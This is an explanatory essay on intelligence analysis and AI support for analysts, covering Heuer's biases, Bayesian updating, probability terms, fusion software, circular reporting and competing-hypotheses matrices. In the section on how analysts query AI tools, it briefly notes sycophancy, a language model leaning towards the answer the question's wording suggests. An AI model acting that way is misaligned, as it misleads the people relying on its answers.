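# AI support for intelligence analysis and how people's use of information affects its errors

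## What intelligence analysts do and how they go wrong

Intelligence analysts judge what is happening in the world, and what is likely to happen next, from information that is incomplete, often secret and sometimes deliberately false. Governments pay for this work because the people who decide on treaties, sanctions and military strikes cannot watch a foreign cabinet or a missile site themselves. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision makers rely on an intelligence service both to gather information and to make sense of it. Analysts now delegate parts of the job to software that searches, ranks, links, summarises and drafts. Some of it runs on language models, AI systems trained to predict text. Whether the result is better than an analyst's unaided work depends on the software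 and on what people ask it, which of its answers they keep and what they check.

### From raw reports to finished intelligence

*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) classifies the information analysts use by its source: human sources such as agents and informants, images from satellites, intercepted communications and other signals, measurements such as acoustic or radiation signatures, and open sources such as newspapers, broadcasts and the web. A raw report conveys what one of these sources said or recorded. If an informant in a defence ministry claims that the army will move on Friday, the officer who passes this on vouches at most that the informant said it. All-source analysis means judging a question from every kind of collected information together. The analyst compares the informant's claim with images of the barracks, intercepted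 orders and the local press, and asks which explanation fits them all. The final product is finished intelligence, a reviewed report that states judgments for decision makers.

For the same project, Susan Hutchins, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card interviewed ten military analysts with an average of ten years' experience. They had to adapt interview methods that researchers had used with firefighters and tank platoon leaders, because those methods focused on choosing a course of action, which analysts rarely do. Analysts sift and correlate information and report on it, and the reader of the report decides what to do. They still make many judgments, such as which information is plausible, which source to trust and how much weight to give each item. Not all of their material is secret. One of the ten had worked on whether President Estrada of the Philippines would stay in office, and had found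 80 percent of the necessary information in open sources.

The customer's deadline usually determines when analysts stop working on a report. In *Exploring the Analytical Processes of Intelligence Analysts* by Chin, Kuchar and Wolf (2009), one analyst explains that a report is finished on whatever day the customer wants it, and that the essential piece of information arrives the day after.

### The sensemaking model

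Pirolli and Card describe the whole process as sensemaking and divide it into two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model that best fits the evidence and revises it as more comes in. Analysts work both from data to theory and from theory to data, mixing the two as opportunity allows, and often return to earlier steps.

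*Human Functions, Machine Tools, and the Role of the Analyst* (Middleton, 2015) describes the stages in a version of this model. Searches of outside data sources fill a "shoebox", named after the boxes in which some analysts kept their index cards. The analyst reads what is there and moves whatever is directly relevant to the question into an evidence file. The analyst then organizes the evidence using a schema, which may be a map, a theory or some other guiding image, and uses it to develop hypotheses and a storyline, and finally a presentation for the reader.

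Chin and colleagues watched analysts do this on a fictional case about an extremist group in the American Northwest. The file contained witness statements, intercepted files, floor plans of the White House and some information about the cheese market. All five participants received it electronically and printed it out. One numbered the documents by relevance, stacked them in that order and copied key facts into a spreadsheet, deleting entries once he was convinced they were irrelevant. Another, who knew about encryption, split the digits in an intercepted email into groups of three to look for a hidden message, but found none. They also disagreed about method: one laid out three rival hypotheses with the evidence for each, while another thought an analyst should begin without a hypothesis. The participants said they often gave up on a systematic approach when they were under time pressure.

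Ten interviews and five people working on a fictional file are thin evidence for a general theory. The case also had no correct solution, so the study shows how analysts work but not which habits produce accurate judgments. The model is still useful for locating errors. If an analyst drops a document from the shoebox, it cannot shape the schema unless the analyst goes back for it, however careful the later reasoning is. When analysts start a search from a theory, they tend to find the material that the theory led them to look for.

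### Heuer's account of error

The standard account of how analysts' thinking goes wrong comes from Richards Heuer, who wrote a series of articles for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects these articles and draws on experiments from cognitive psychology. Heuer argued that when a judgment turns out wrong, the information was usually sound and the fault lay in an assumption that nobody had challenged.

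Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to its starting point. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of the same book, Heuer describes an experiment in which people estimated what share of United Nations members are African countries. Those who started from 10 percent gave an average estimate of 25 percent, and those who started from 65 percent gave an average of 45 percent. In an intelligence office, the starting point is often the last published estimate, which an analyst inherits with the job. Telling people about anchoring does little to remove it.

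Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that fit what one already believes. Relatedly, people often keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Heuer cites an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received feedback that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the experimenters explained the deception, participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. Heuer tentatively suggests that they had already found reasons for their apparent success or failure and continued to believe those reasons. An analyst who learns that a long-standing source was under hostile control is in the same position, having already formed impressions from that source's reports. Heuer's general advice was to try to disprove the explanation one favours. To help analysts do this, he devised analysis of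 competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against every rival explanation.

Mirror-imaging means filling a gap in knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own side would. In 1977 US intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Heuer writes that many people, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

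Analysts also neglect evidence that they do not have. Heuer illustrates this with a study in which experienced car mechanics divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the causes shown in a diagram of why a car might not start. Some mechanics saw a version with three of the seven main branches missing. They should have moved all the breakdowns that belonged to those branches to "other problems", but that category grew by only half as much as it should have. People who were not mechanics did worse. The mechanics had a tidy diagram and a familiar subject, and an analyst who studies a closed government has neither.

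Several of these errors occurred together before India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which surprised US intelligence despite reports of preparations. Analysts had assumed that fear of US economic sanctions would keep the new Indian government from testing. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". Heuer compares the case with Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks. Ben-Zvi found that whenever specific signs of an attack contradicted a broad strategic assumption, the assumption prevailed, and nobody re-examined it as contrary reports accumulated.

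Ben-Zvi concluded that analysts should give such signs more weight. That is hard to judge from his sample, because he chose cases already known to have ended in surprise. The sample includes no cases in which analysts rightly discounted an alarming report. We would need to know how often such reports turn out to be true to say how much weight they deserve.

### How far one report should move a judgment

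Suppose that 1 percent of the cargo ships on a certain route carry missile parts. This is the base rate, meaning how common something is before any evidence about the particular case is considered. A report now names one ship as a carrier, and such a report is nine times more probable if the ship carries parts than if it does not. That figure of nine is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the two when the base rate is written as odds:

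1/99 × 9 = 9/99 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 amount to one chance in twelve, or about 8 percent.

Counting ships makes the result easier to understand. If 10 of 1,000 ships carry parts, and reports name 90 percent of the carriers and wrongly name 10 percent of the other ships, a ratio of nine to one, then the reports name 108 ships, of which 9 are carriers and 99 are false alarms. The one carrier that no report names is a miss. An analyst who demands stronger evidence before raising the alarm will have fewer false alarms but more misses, and no threshold eliminates both. The Indian tests were a miss, and the 2002 US estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was a false alarm.

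A second report of the same quality, from an independent source, would multiply the odds by nine again and bring the probability to 45 percent. If both reports originated with one informant, the probability stays at 8 percent. Heuer likewise notes that a consistent set of related reports may be no more informative than a single one.

His example comes from the Vietnam War. A pilot who identifies jets correctly 80 percent of the time in tests reports that an attacking jet was Cambodian, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. People commonly put the probability that the jet was Cambodian at 80 percent. The correct probability is 41 percent, because Vietnamese jets are so common that the pilot would mistake more of them for Cambodian jets than there would be Cambodian jets correctly identified.

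The result of this arithmetic depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio, which are often personal judgments because nobody has a table of how often governments in India's position test a bomb. One way to check such judgments is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A single outcome is little evidence of calibration, since an event with an 8 percent chance sometimes occurs. But if the judgments are well calibrated, about eight of every hundred events given an 8 percent chance should occur. In the experiments that Heuer cites, people gave ranges they thought had, say, a 75 percent chance of containing the true figure, but the true figure fell outside far more than a quarter of the time.

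### Directive 203 and the language of probability

The analyst still has to convey that 8 percent to a reader, which is hard to do in ordinary words. Heuer describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and meant a chance of about 30 percent. A colleague who had helped prepare the article put the chance at about 80 percent. Both thought they agreed until someone asked them for numbers.

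US intelligence agencies have had common rules for analysis since 2007. The National Intelligence University traces them to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Iraq weapons estimate. The rules are set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The January 2015 text is still in force in 2026, with later technical amendments that include a duty to train analysts in the standards every year. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in July 2026.

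Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of tradecraft, the profession's word for its working methods. Several of these bear on the errors that Heuer described. Analysts must assess the quality of their sources, keep information apart from assumptions, explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, examine alternative hypotheses and state whether a judgment has changed since the last report. The other standards concern relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy and the use of visual material. For probabilities, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

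| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ship in the example is therefore "very unlikely" to carry missile parts. The directive uses "confidence" to mean how sure the analyst is of the grounds for that judgment, which is separate from the probability. Confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's grasp of the topic. A report must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. For example, an analyst might write that the ship is very unlikely to carry missile parts, then add in a new sentence that confidence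 is low because the judgment depends on one informant. If both were in one sentence, a reader could easily take "low confidence" to mean "improbable".

Confidence levels are defined less exactly than probability terms. The 2007 directive did not define them, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies then used them inconsistently. The 2015 text lists what confidence may depend on but sets no thresholds for high or low. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, a security affairs outlet, also criticizes the probability scale as prone to miscalculation and misunderstanding. Another article there warns that tradecraft can turn into a performance for its own sake. That risk is real because agencies review their reports against these standards, and a report can have well-described sources and a correct probability term but a wrong conclusion.

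### AI in the work by late 2026

In 2015, Middleton described a division of labour in which tools mostly stored, sorted and retrieved information, while the analyst defined the question, chose the schema and wrote the argument. By then, many officials were tired of software after a rush of purchases following the 2001 attacks. Middleton heard one senior executive say they hoped never to see another demonstration.

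Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports on a speech that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave on April 9, 2026. Ellis said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Over the next few years, it intends to build AI "coworkers" into the platforms that analysts use. These would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, with humans still involved. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

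On June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has argued that there is no risk-free approach and that the agency cannot wait for one.

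A year earlier, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research institute, had given the US Air Force more guarded advice in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*. They recommended that analysts learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors, and that the Air Force plan for the possible loss of analysts' own skills. A key judgment drafted by AI gives an analyst a starting point, and Heuer's experiments give reason to expect that an analyst who edits the draft will end up closer to it than one who began with the evidence. The draft could therefore influence the analyst's conclusions, despite Ellis's assurance that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

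## How people's handling of information causes errors in AI systems

Analysts affect the AI drafts that can influence their conclusions. They word the questions, choose the documents and correct the first answers, all of which change what the system returns. Researchers call this side of the work human information interaction, meaning what people do with information itself (asking, selecting, reading, correcting, passing on), whatever device they use. For example, searching for a ship under a name that its owners dropped last year is a problem with the information and would also occur with a card index, whereas being unable to find the right menu is a problem with the computer.

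### From Gershon to Fidel

Nahum Gershon introduced the term in 1995. According to Stephen Russell, Ira Moskowitz and Adrienne Raglin, he used it to describe how people relate to and process information "regardless of the medium connecting the two". Their chapter in *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to AI. *Pioneering models for information interaction in the context of information seeking* lists six similar terms that researchers have used since the 1990s, including "interactive information seeking".

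Gary Marchionini, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, defined the term more exactly. In *From Information Retrieval to Information Interaction* (Marchionini, 2004), he argued that retrieval research had begun to take account of the searcher's attention and mental effort. In *Human–information interaction research and development* (Marchionini, 2008), he defined interaction as a series of exchanges that change everyone and everything taking part. Someone who reads a printed report only uses it, because the reader changes and the report does not. When a search engine records a click and shows different results the next time, both the searcher and the search engine have changed. Marchionini conceded that most of the change was still on the human side, but he expected the two sides to become more equal.

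Raya Fidel's book *Human Information Interaction* (2012) then connected this research with the design of information systems, as Information Matters' *The Changing Landscape of Human Information Interaction* (2022) describes. Russell, Moskowitz and Raglin adopt Fidel's principle that designers must understand what work people do, in what setting and why. The US Army Research Laboratory also sponsored work on the subject, which the National Academies' *Information Sciences* lists among the laboratory's research areas that a panel reviewed in 2017.

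### AI as a go-between

Russell, Raglin and Moskowitz, who worked at Army and Navy laboratories, expect people to deal less with particular devices and more with information. They expect AI to do much of this for them, as a "proxy". People must then interpret what the proxy returns, which is itself information. This creates a loop that can both "minimize and amplify" the opportunities for error. Russell presented the argument about AI in a keynote talk at a Stanford symposium in March 2016, and the chapter followed in 2017.

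Russell and his co-authors expect AI to increase the total amount of error. They argue that errors mostly arise where the parts of a system interact, for example where a program's logic meets its data, and that AI multiplies these interactions because a machine handles far more items than a person can. Their chapter is a review with no experiment of its own, and its conclusion does not follow, because the number of errors depends on the error rate as well as the number of interactions. A tool that makes ten times as many lookups as an analyst, with a hundredth of the error rate, makes a tenth as many errors. They accept that AI may reduce human error, but suspect that the machine will then become the source of error instead.

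Their point about hidden errors is more convincing. It uses the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active errors, which the person doing the task makes, and latent errors, which someone made earlier or elsewhere and which stay hidden until conditions expose them. An analyst who types the wrong ship's name makes an active error, while a technician who leaves a month of port records out of a search index makes a latent one, which does no harm until a question depends on that month. Machine learning adds latent errors because a flaw in the training data passes into the model and then to everyone who relies on it.

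Russell and his co-authors propose that AI systems explain their results, with probabilities, so that people can trace an error to its cause. This would help with the missing port records if the explanation listed the months the tool had searched. But an explanation is also more output for the analyst to interpret, so by the paper's reasoning it adds another chance for error.

### Five contacts in one query

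Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a cargo ship carries missile parts, and uses a tool that searches a store of reports and summarises what it finds. The analyst handles the information on five occasions: when asking for it, selecting it, reading it, correcting it and passing it on.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI tool, "Did the ship load missile parts in March?" The tool returns the material that best matches the wording, so a report of loading in February may never appear. It may also miss reports that use the ship's former name if the analyst knows that name but leaves it out. Even when a question is well phrased, the tool can misinterpret it, and a language model may lean towards the answer suggested by the question's wording, a tendency known as sycophancy.

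Another risk at this point is that no answer exists. Marchionini observes that information retrieval implies that the information exists, whereas people may need something that nobody has recorded. Russell and his co-authors, drawing on Michael Albers, distinguish simple questions that one can look up from complex ones where nobody can tell whether the information is complete. Most questions about a closed government are complex, but a search tool that always returns its ten closest matches can make them look simple.

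Next, the analyst opens six of the twenty results and gives three to the tool to summarise. If the analyst already suspects the ship and has chosen the three most incriminating reports, the summary may be accurate and still mislead, because the reports behind it are one-sided. Some tools also treat a selection as a sign of what is relevant and rank later results accordingly, a technique called relevance feedback. The analyst's suspicion then affects the next search. Marchionini points out that systems can use other people's clicks in the same way, so a colleague's hunch may also influence the results.

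The system receives less information while the analyst reads the summary, though a tool may record scrolling and pauses. Marchionini cites an experiment with screen capture and eye tracking in which reference librarians could interpret small signs in a searcher's behaviour, such as mouse movements and skipped results. He expected researchers to automate this. Most of the change at this stage takes place in the analyst's mind. In a model by Elaine Toms that Russell and his co-authors describe, readers scan until a cue catches their attention, then stop to examine it or move on. An analyst who scans the summary this way can easily miss the word "reportedly".

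Pawlick-Potts argues in *Is anybody in there?* that trust in the tool makes such oversights more likely, because people who trust a search system stop examining its results critically, and that they may trust it without evidence that it is reliable. Pawlick-Potts cites an experiment in which viewers who watched news segments on a television labelled as a news specialist rated them more highly than viewers who watched the same segments on a general-purpose set. The paper proposes a model and does not measure how often misplaced trust leads searchers into error. Still, the television experiment suggests that a label such as "AI analyst" could affect how closely people read.

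The analyst may then edit, reject or confirm the summary, and the tool returns a new version or stores the old one as approved. *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* describes experiments on this step in a simulated intelligence and surveillance task. Participants reported what they had seen in ordinary language. A conversational program translated each report into a structured form that both people and machines could read, and participants accepted or rejected the translation. The program was right 92 percent of the time, but participants also accepted some wrong translations. The researchers hypothesize that the program's usual accuracy made people complacent. If a user accepted every translation, 8 of every 100 reports would be wrong but recorded as approved.

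Finally, the analyst pastes the result into a report or saves it to a shared store. This adds a new document to the system, which a colleague's later search may return. If the analyst has dropped the words "according to one informant", the colleague sees a plain statement of fact. The colleague may also mistake the document for a second source.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and joint errors

Reason also classified human errors by how they happen. In a slip, a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by typing 2015 instead of 2025. In a lapse, the person forgets part of the plan. An analyst may forget to open the original report after a phone call, or to turn off a date filter from the previous search. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong, as when an analyst searches only for evidence that the ship is guilty.

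These errors need different remedies. A tool can catch many slips by asking the user to confirm a year such as 2015, and can prevent some lapses by displaying the active filter in large type. Neither measure helps with a mistake, because the analyst gets what they asked for. The confirmation bias that Heuer described produces mistakes in this sense, and a faster search tool lets an analyst carry out the wrong plan more thoroughly.

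Reason's categories depend on what a person intended, so they do not transfer easily to machines. Russell and his co-authors use Giuseppe Primiero's scheme, which redefines the terms for information systems. A "mistake" is a fault in how designers described or structured the problem, and a "slip" is a loss of efficiency or performance. In their example, a scheduling assistant works from incomplete calendars and arranges a meeting without the people it needed.

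Comparing a tool's input with its output often shows whether an error is human or the machine's. The error is human if the analyst types the wrong year and the tool correctly returns that year's records, but it is the machine's if the question and the records are right and the summary names the wrong port. Google PAIR, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research group, warns that designers of conventional software tend to blame users for "misuse", and that what counts as an error depends partly on what the user expects. For instance, someone who believes that a music service draws only on their favourites will see an unfamiliar genre as a fault, while someone who expects a wider range will not. Similarly, an analyst who wrongly believes that a tool searches every archive will take "no results" to mean that no reports exist.

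Some errors occur only when the person and the AI both contribute to them. In the experiment with the conversational program, a false record required a wrong translation and a person who accepted it. A joint error can also occur when neither has done anything wrong on its own. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research on AI assistance, including an experiment in radiology, which found that people don't account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. In the earlier example of the cargo ship, the analyst and the tool might each use the same informant's report and correctly arrive at 8 percent. If the analyst then treats the tool's result as independent support, the analyst will reach 45 percent without any new information. The researchers suggest training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using.

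Russell and his co-authors expect the line between human and machine error to blur, and give the example of the first fatal crash of a Tesla under automated driving. The car's sensors failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, and the driver may have been watching a film. They quote the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that in a complex system "there is never one 'true' story of what happened". That seems too pessimistic for a query, because a tool can log the question, the documents, the summary and every edit, and the log would usually show at which contact an error entered. The log cannot show what the analyst was thinking, so it may not reveal whether a wrong search term was a slip or a mistake.

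### What each step can lose

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, sets a limit on what a chain of processing can deliver. Let X be the fact of interest, Y a report about it and Z a summary made from the report alone. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much the report reduces uncertainty about the fact on average. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

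for any chain X → Y → Z. In other words, the summary cannot contain more information about the fact than the report did. The proof is short. One can split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information about the fact that the summary adds for someone who already has the report. In this chain it is zero, because the summary depends on the fact only through the report. The last term, I(X;Y|Z), cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

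Suppose that X is whether a convoy has left its base, and that yes and no are equally likely. A tool that reads images reports the answer but flips it 10 percent of the time. A second tool summarises that report and also flips it 10 percent of the time, independently of the first. The final answer is wrong when exactly one of them flips it:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The total error is 18 percent. It falls just short of 20 because two flips cancel out in 1 percent of cases. For a balanced yes-or-no question, a report with error rate p carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

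H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives about 0.53 bits of information after the first tool and 0.32 after the second. After five such steps, the error rate would be 34 percent and only 0.08 bits would remain. The likelihood ratio also falls, from 9 after one step to about 4.6 after two. For the cargo ship, a report that had passed through both steps would raise the probability from 1 percent to about 4 percent, compared with 8 percent after one step.

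The total error of 18 percent is based on the assumption that the two tools fail independently. In practice, both may fail on the same blurred image or badly translated sentence. The total error will then be different, but the inequality will still hold.

Bits also do not measure how much a message matters. Russell and his co-authors give the example of Paul Revere's signal in the American Revolution, which used a single bit, one lantern or two, to tell the colonists which way the British were coming. A summary could keep nearly all the information in a long report but lose the one bit that a decision depends on.

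Despite the inequality, an analyst can sometimes learn more from a summary than from the original report. The inequality compares what a perfect reader could extract from each, but an analyst with 200 pages and half an hour might read only 20 of them. That partial reading is also a processing step, and it may lose far more than the summary does. If the crucial sentence is equally likely to be on any page, the analyst has a 10 percent chance of seeing it, so a summary that includes it 80 percent of the time is much better. A summary is also better when the report is in a language that the analyst cannot read. An analyst with time to read the whole report has less to gain from the summary and can use the original to check it.

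The limit also applies only while everything comes from the same report. If the tool retrieves a new source, such as a second image of the base, it gets information about the convoy that did not pass through the first report. Two independent reports that are each wrong 10 percent of the time carry about 0.74 bits together, compared with 0.53 for one of them and 0.32 for a report that has passed through two steps in a row, each with a 10 percent error rate. If the new source is a copy of the first report, the total stays at 0.53 bits. A language model may also add something from its training data, which can be useful background or false.

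## Software that combines evidence and compares hypotheses

A second report about a ship adds information only if it describes the same ship as the first and comes from a different source. Raw reports seldom make either point clear. Analysts therefore use information fusion software, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one account of people, objects and events. They also use methods and programs that test this account against rival explanations.

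### From separate records to one picture

Fusion software first extracts details such as names and dates from each source. Suppose a program reads the intercepted message, "Halden Star sails Friday, Rashidi has paid." It marks the Halden Star as a ship, Friday as a date and Rashidi as a person, and stores each in a database. Another program turns a satellite image into an entry for a hull about 140 metres long at a certain berth. Rashidi may be a company, but someone who later finds the name listed as a person may not realise that the label was a guess.

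The next step is entity matching, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person or ship. Suppose that 1,000 ships work the region, and that a port log has an entry with the same name and flag as the ship in an informant's report. Before anyone compares the details, the odds that this entry is the informant's ship are 1 to 999. Two records of one ship might agree on the name 80 percent of the time, allowing for misspellings and changes of name, while records of different ships agree on it 0.2 percent of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of 400. If flags agree 90 percent of the time for the same ship and 10 percent for different ships, the flag adds a ratio of 9:

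1/999 × 400 × 9 ≈ 3.6

Odds of 3.6 to 1 equal a probability of 78 percent. If the flags differ, the program multiplies the odds by 1/9 instead of 9, and the probability falls to 4 percent.

This multiplication treats the name and the flag as independent clues. An owner who wants to hide a ship may change both at once, and a program that counts the two differences separately will then overestimate the probability that there are two ships. A ship's International Maritime Organization number is a much better clue because it stays with the hull when the name and flag change, but an informant on the dock may not have noted it.

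A matching program typically merges two records if their match score is above one threshold, keeps them apart if it is below a lower one, and refers the cases in between to a person. A wrong merge gives an innocent ship another ship's history, while a missed match leaves the evidence about one ship in two files, neither of which may look alarming.

The program then links the matched entities, for example by recording that Rashidi paid for the Halden Star's voyage. With enough links, times and places, it can build a picture of the situation: who is moving what, where and with whose money. Errors accumulate along the way. A line between a ship and a broker on an analyst's chart depends on two extractions, two matches and one judgment about how the two are related. If each extraction is right 95 percent of the time, each of the other three steps is right 90 percent of the time, and the errors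 are independent, the whole link is right about 66 percent of the time:

0.95² × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66

### The design by Llinas and Rogova

*Reexamining Computational Support for Intelligence Analysis* (2017), a review by Llinas, Rogova and colleagues, found that most existing tools drew their entities from a single source and linked them in pairs. The review refers to commercial products such as IBM's Analyst's Notebook and Palantir. The tools often treated the extracted entities as correct and showed the links "mostly as if uncertainty did not exist". Analysts then had to combine the links into a full account by hand, which the researchers thought overloaded them.

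Llinas and Rogova's team proposed combining data fusion with structured argument. Their design builds on their earlier system, which combines "hard" data from sensors with "soft" data from text. A second component builds arguments for and against each hypothesis and places them within rival stories about what is happening. Each story arranges events in a sensible order, and the arguments show which of those events have supporting evidence. Both are necessary because a good story can be persuasive even where evidence is missing. The evidence scholar David Schum, whom the team cites, called narratives in intelligence analysis "Necessary but Often Dangerous" in the title of a 2005 paper.

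Other software had already used stories. Goel, Sinharoy and colleagues built Stab2, which generates several crime stories from a stream of mixed events, calculates a confidence value for each and lets the user edit the stories. *Belief-based hybrid argumentation for threat assessment* describes an assistant that treats each uncertain message as part of several possible stories and weighs the arguments on both sides.

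To handle uncertainty, Llinas, Rogova and colleagues (2018), in a conference paper with the same title as the 2017 chapter, use the Transferable Belief Model, developed by Philippe Smets. In this model, one can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose an informant says that a ship carries missile parts, and the analyst considers the informant 60 percent reliable. The model puts 0.6 on missile parts. The remaining 0.4 stays on "missile parts or farm machinery", because an unreliable informant gives no reason to prefer either. An image specialist, whom the analyst considers 50 percent reliable, says that the cargo is farm machinery. The model combines the two by multiplying:

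| | Specialist: machinery (0.5) | Specialist: no information (0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Informant: missile parts (0.6)** | Contradiction: 0.3 | Missile parts: 0.3 |
| **Informant: no information (0.4)** | Machinery: 0.2 | Either: 0.2 |

The model can keep the 0.3 for contradiction as a warning that one source is wrong or that the true cargo is not on the list. The team calls allowing for unlisted answers an "Open-World approach". If someone must act, the model sets the contradiction aside, leaving 0.7, and divides the undecided 0.2 equally. Missile parts then get (0.3 + 0.1)/0.7, or 57 percent.

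The equal division is a problem when one explanation is much rarer than the other. If only 1 percent of ships carry missile parts, 57 percent is far too high, and the analyst has to enter the base rate as additional evidence. The rule for combining the two reports also assumes they come from separate sources. Llinas and Rogova's team argued that the design would make analysts more efficient and effective, but their project only specified it and did not measure how analysts performed with it.

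### One source counted several times

Circular reporting occurs when information from one source reaches the analyst by several routes and is counted as coming from several sources. Suppose an informant tells one agency that a ship carries missile parts. The agency passes the claim to an allied service without naming the informant, the ally rewrites it for its own readers, and an official mentions it to a newspaper. The analyst now has three documents with different authors, dates and wording, so a search for duplicate text may not connect them.

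In the earlier cargo ship example, one report with a likelihood ratio of 9 raised the probability from 1 percent to about 8 percent, and counting it twice raised it to 45 percent. Counting it three times raises it to 88 percent, even though the informant made only one report.

In practice, analysts often suspect a common source but cannot confirm it. Suppose, as before, that a report names 90 percent of the ships that carry parts and 10 percent of those that do not. Let c be the chance that the second report merely copies the first. A copy would name the ship in any case, so the likelihood ratio of the second report is

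(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Probability that the ship carries parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9 | 45% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 30% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 14% |
| 100% | 1 | 8% |

Even a 10 percent chance that the second report is a copy of the first lowers the final probability by a third. The effect is this large because two independent reports would rarely both name an innocent ship, but a copy always repeats the first report's mistake.

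Software can prevent double counting if it stores the provenance of each statement, the record of where it came from and what people or programs did to it. It can then group reports by original source and count each group once. But agencies withhold provenance to protect their informants, so the program may have to infer a common origin from shared details, such as the same misspelt name, which is another matching problem with its own errors.

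### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) begins after the evidence has been gathered, and analysts can do it on paper. They list the possible explanations and the evidence, then rate how consistent each item is with each explanation, commonly from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. They remove evidence that does not help distinguish the explanations. They then add up only the negative ratings and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check whether the result depends on a few items, report how likely each explanation is and name future events that would change the conclusion.

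A matrix for the cargo ship might look like this:

| Evidence | Missile parts | Farm machinery | Smuggled cigarettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manifest lists farm machinery | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| The ship turned off its transponder for two nights | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| The port used its heaviest crane | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| An informant says an arms broker paid the freight | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| The buyer has no known link to a weapons programme | −1 | +1 | 0 |
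| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−3** | **−3** |

The missile parts hypothesis scores best. The manifest makes no difference, because smugglers of any kind would also write "farm machinery". This row would show that to an analyst who had started out believing the manifest. The matrix also shows that the ranking depends on the informant's report, without which missile parts and farm machinery tie at −1.

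With this scoring, an explanation can win by being vague. If the analyst adds a column for "some other cargo" and rates every item 0, that explanation wins because nothing counts against it. Under Bayes' rule, an explanation gains support when it makes the evidence more probable than its rivals do, so a vague one would gain little support.

The matrix also has no place for the base rate. Suppose the evidence as a whole is 20 times as probable if the ship carries missile parts as it is if the ship carries farm machinery, but 60 times as many ships on the route carry farm machinery. Farm machinery is still three times as likely, even though missile parts score better in the matrix. Circular reporting can also distort the scores. If a newspaper repeats the informant's claim and the analyst enters it as a new row, the score for farm machinery falls from −3 to −5 even though there is no new evidence.

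### Evidence trees

Schum and the computer scientist Gheorghe Tecuci worked on a different method, in which the analyst breaks a hypothesis into smaller ones until each is simple enough to check against evidence. *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, by Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, describes TIACRITIS, a program that helps build these trees of hypotheses. In its example, a fictional analyst named Mavis reads in a newspaper that a canister of radioactive caesium-137 is missing from a company's warehouse in Maryland.

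Mavis suspects that someone will set off a dirty bomb in Washington. Getting from the newspaper report to that conclusion takes five steps: the canister is really missing, someone stole it, the thief has ties to a terrorist organisation, the organisation will build a bomb, and it will use the bomb in Washington. Each step has alternatives; for example, the newspaper may be wrong, or an employee may have misplaced the canister. Writing out the chain shows how weak it could be. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the one before, the chance of the bomb would be about 17 percent.

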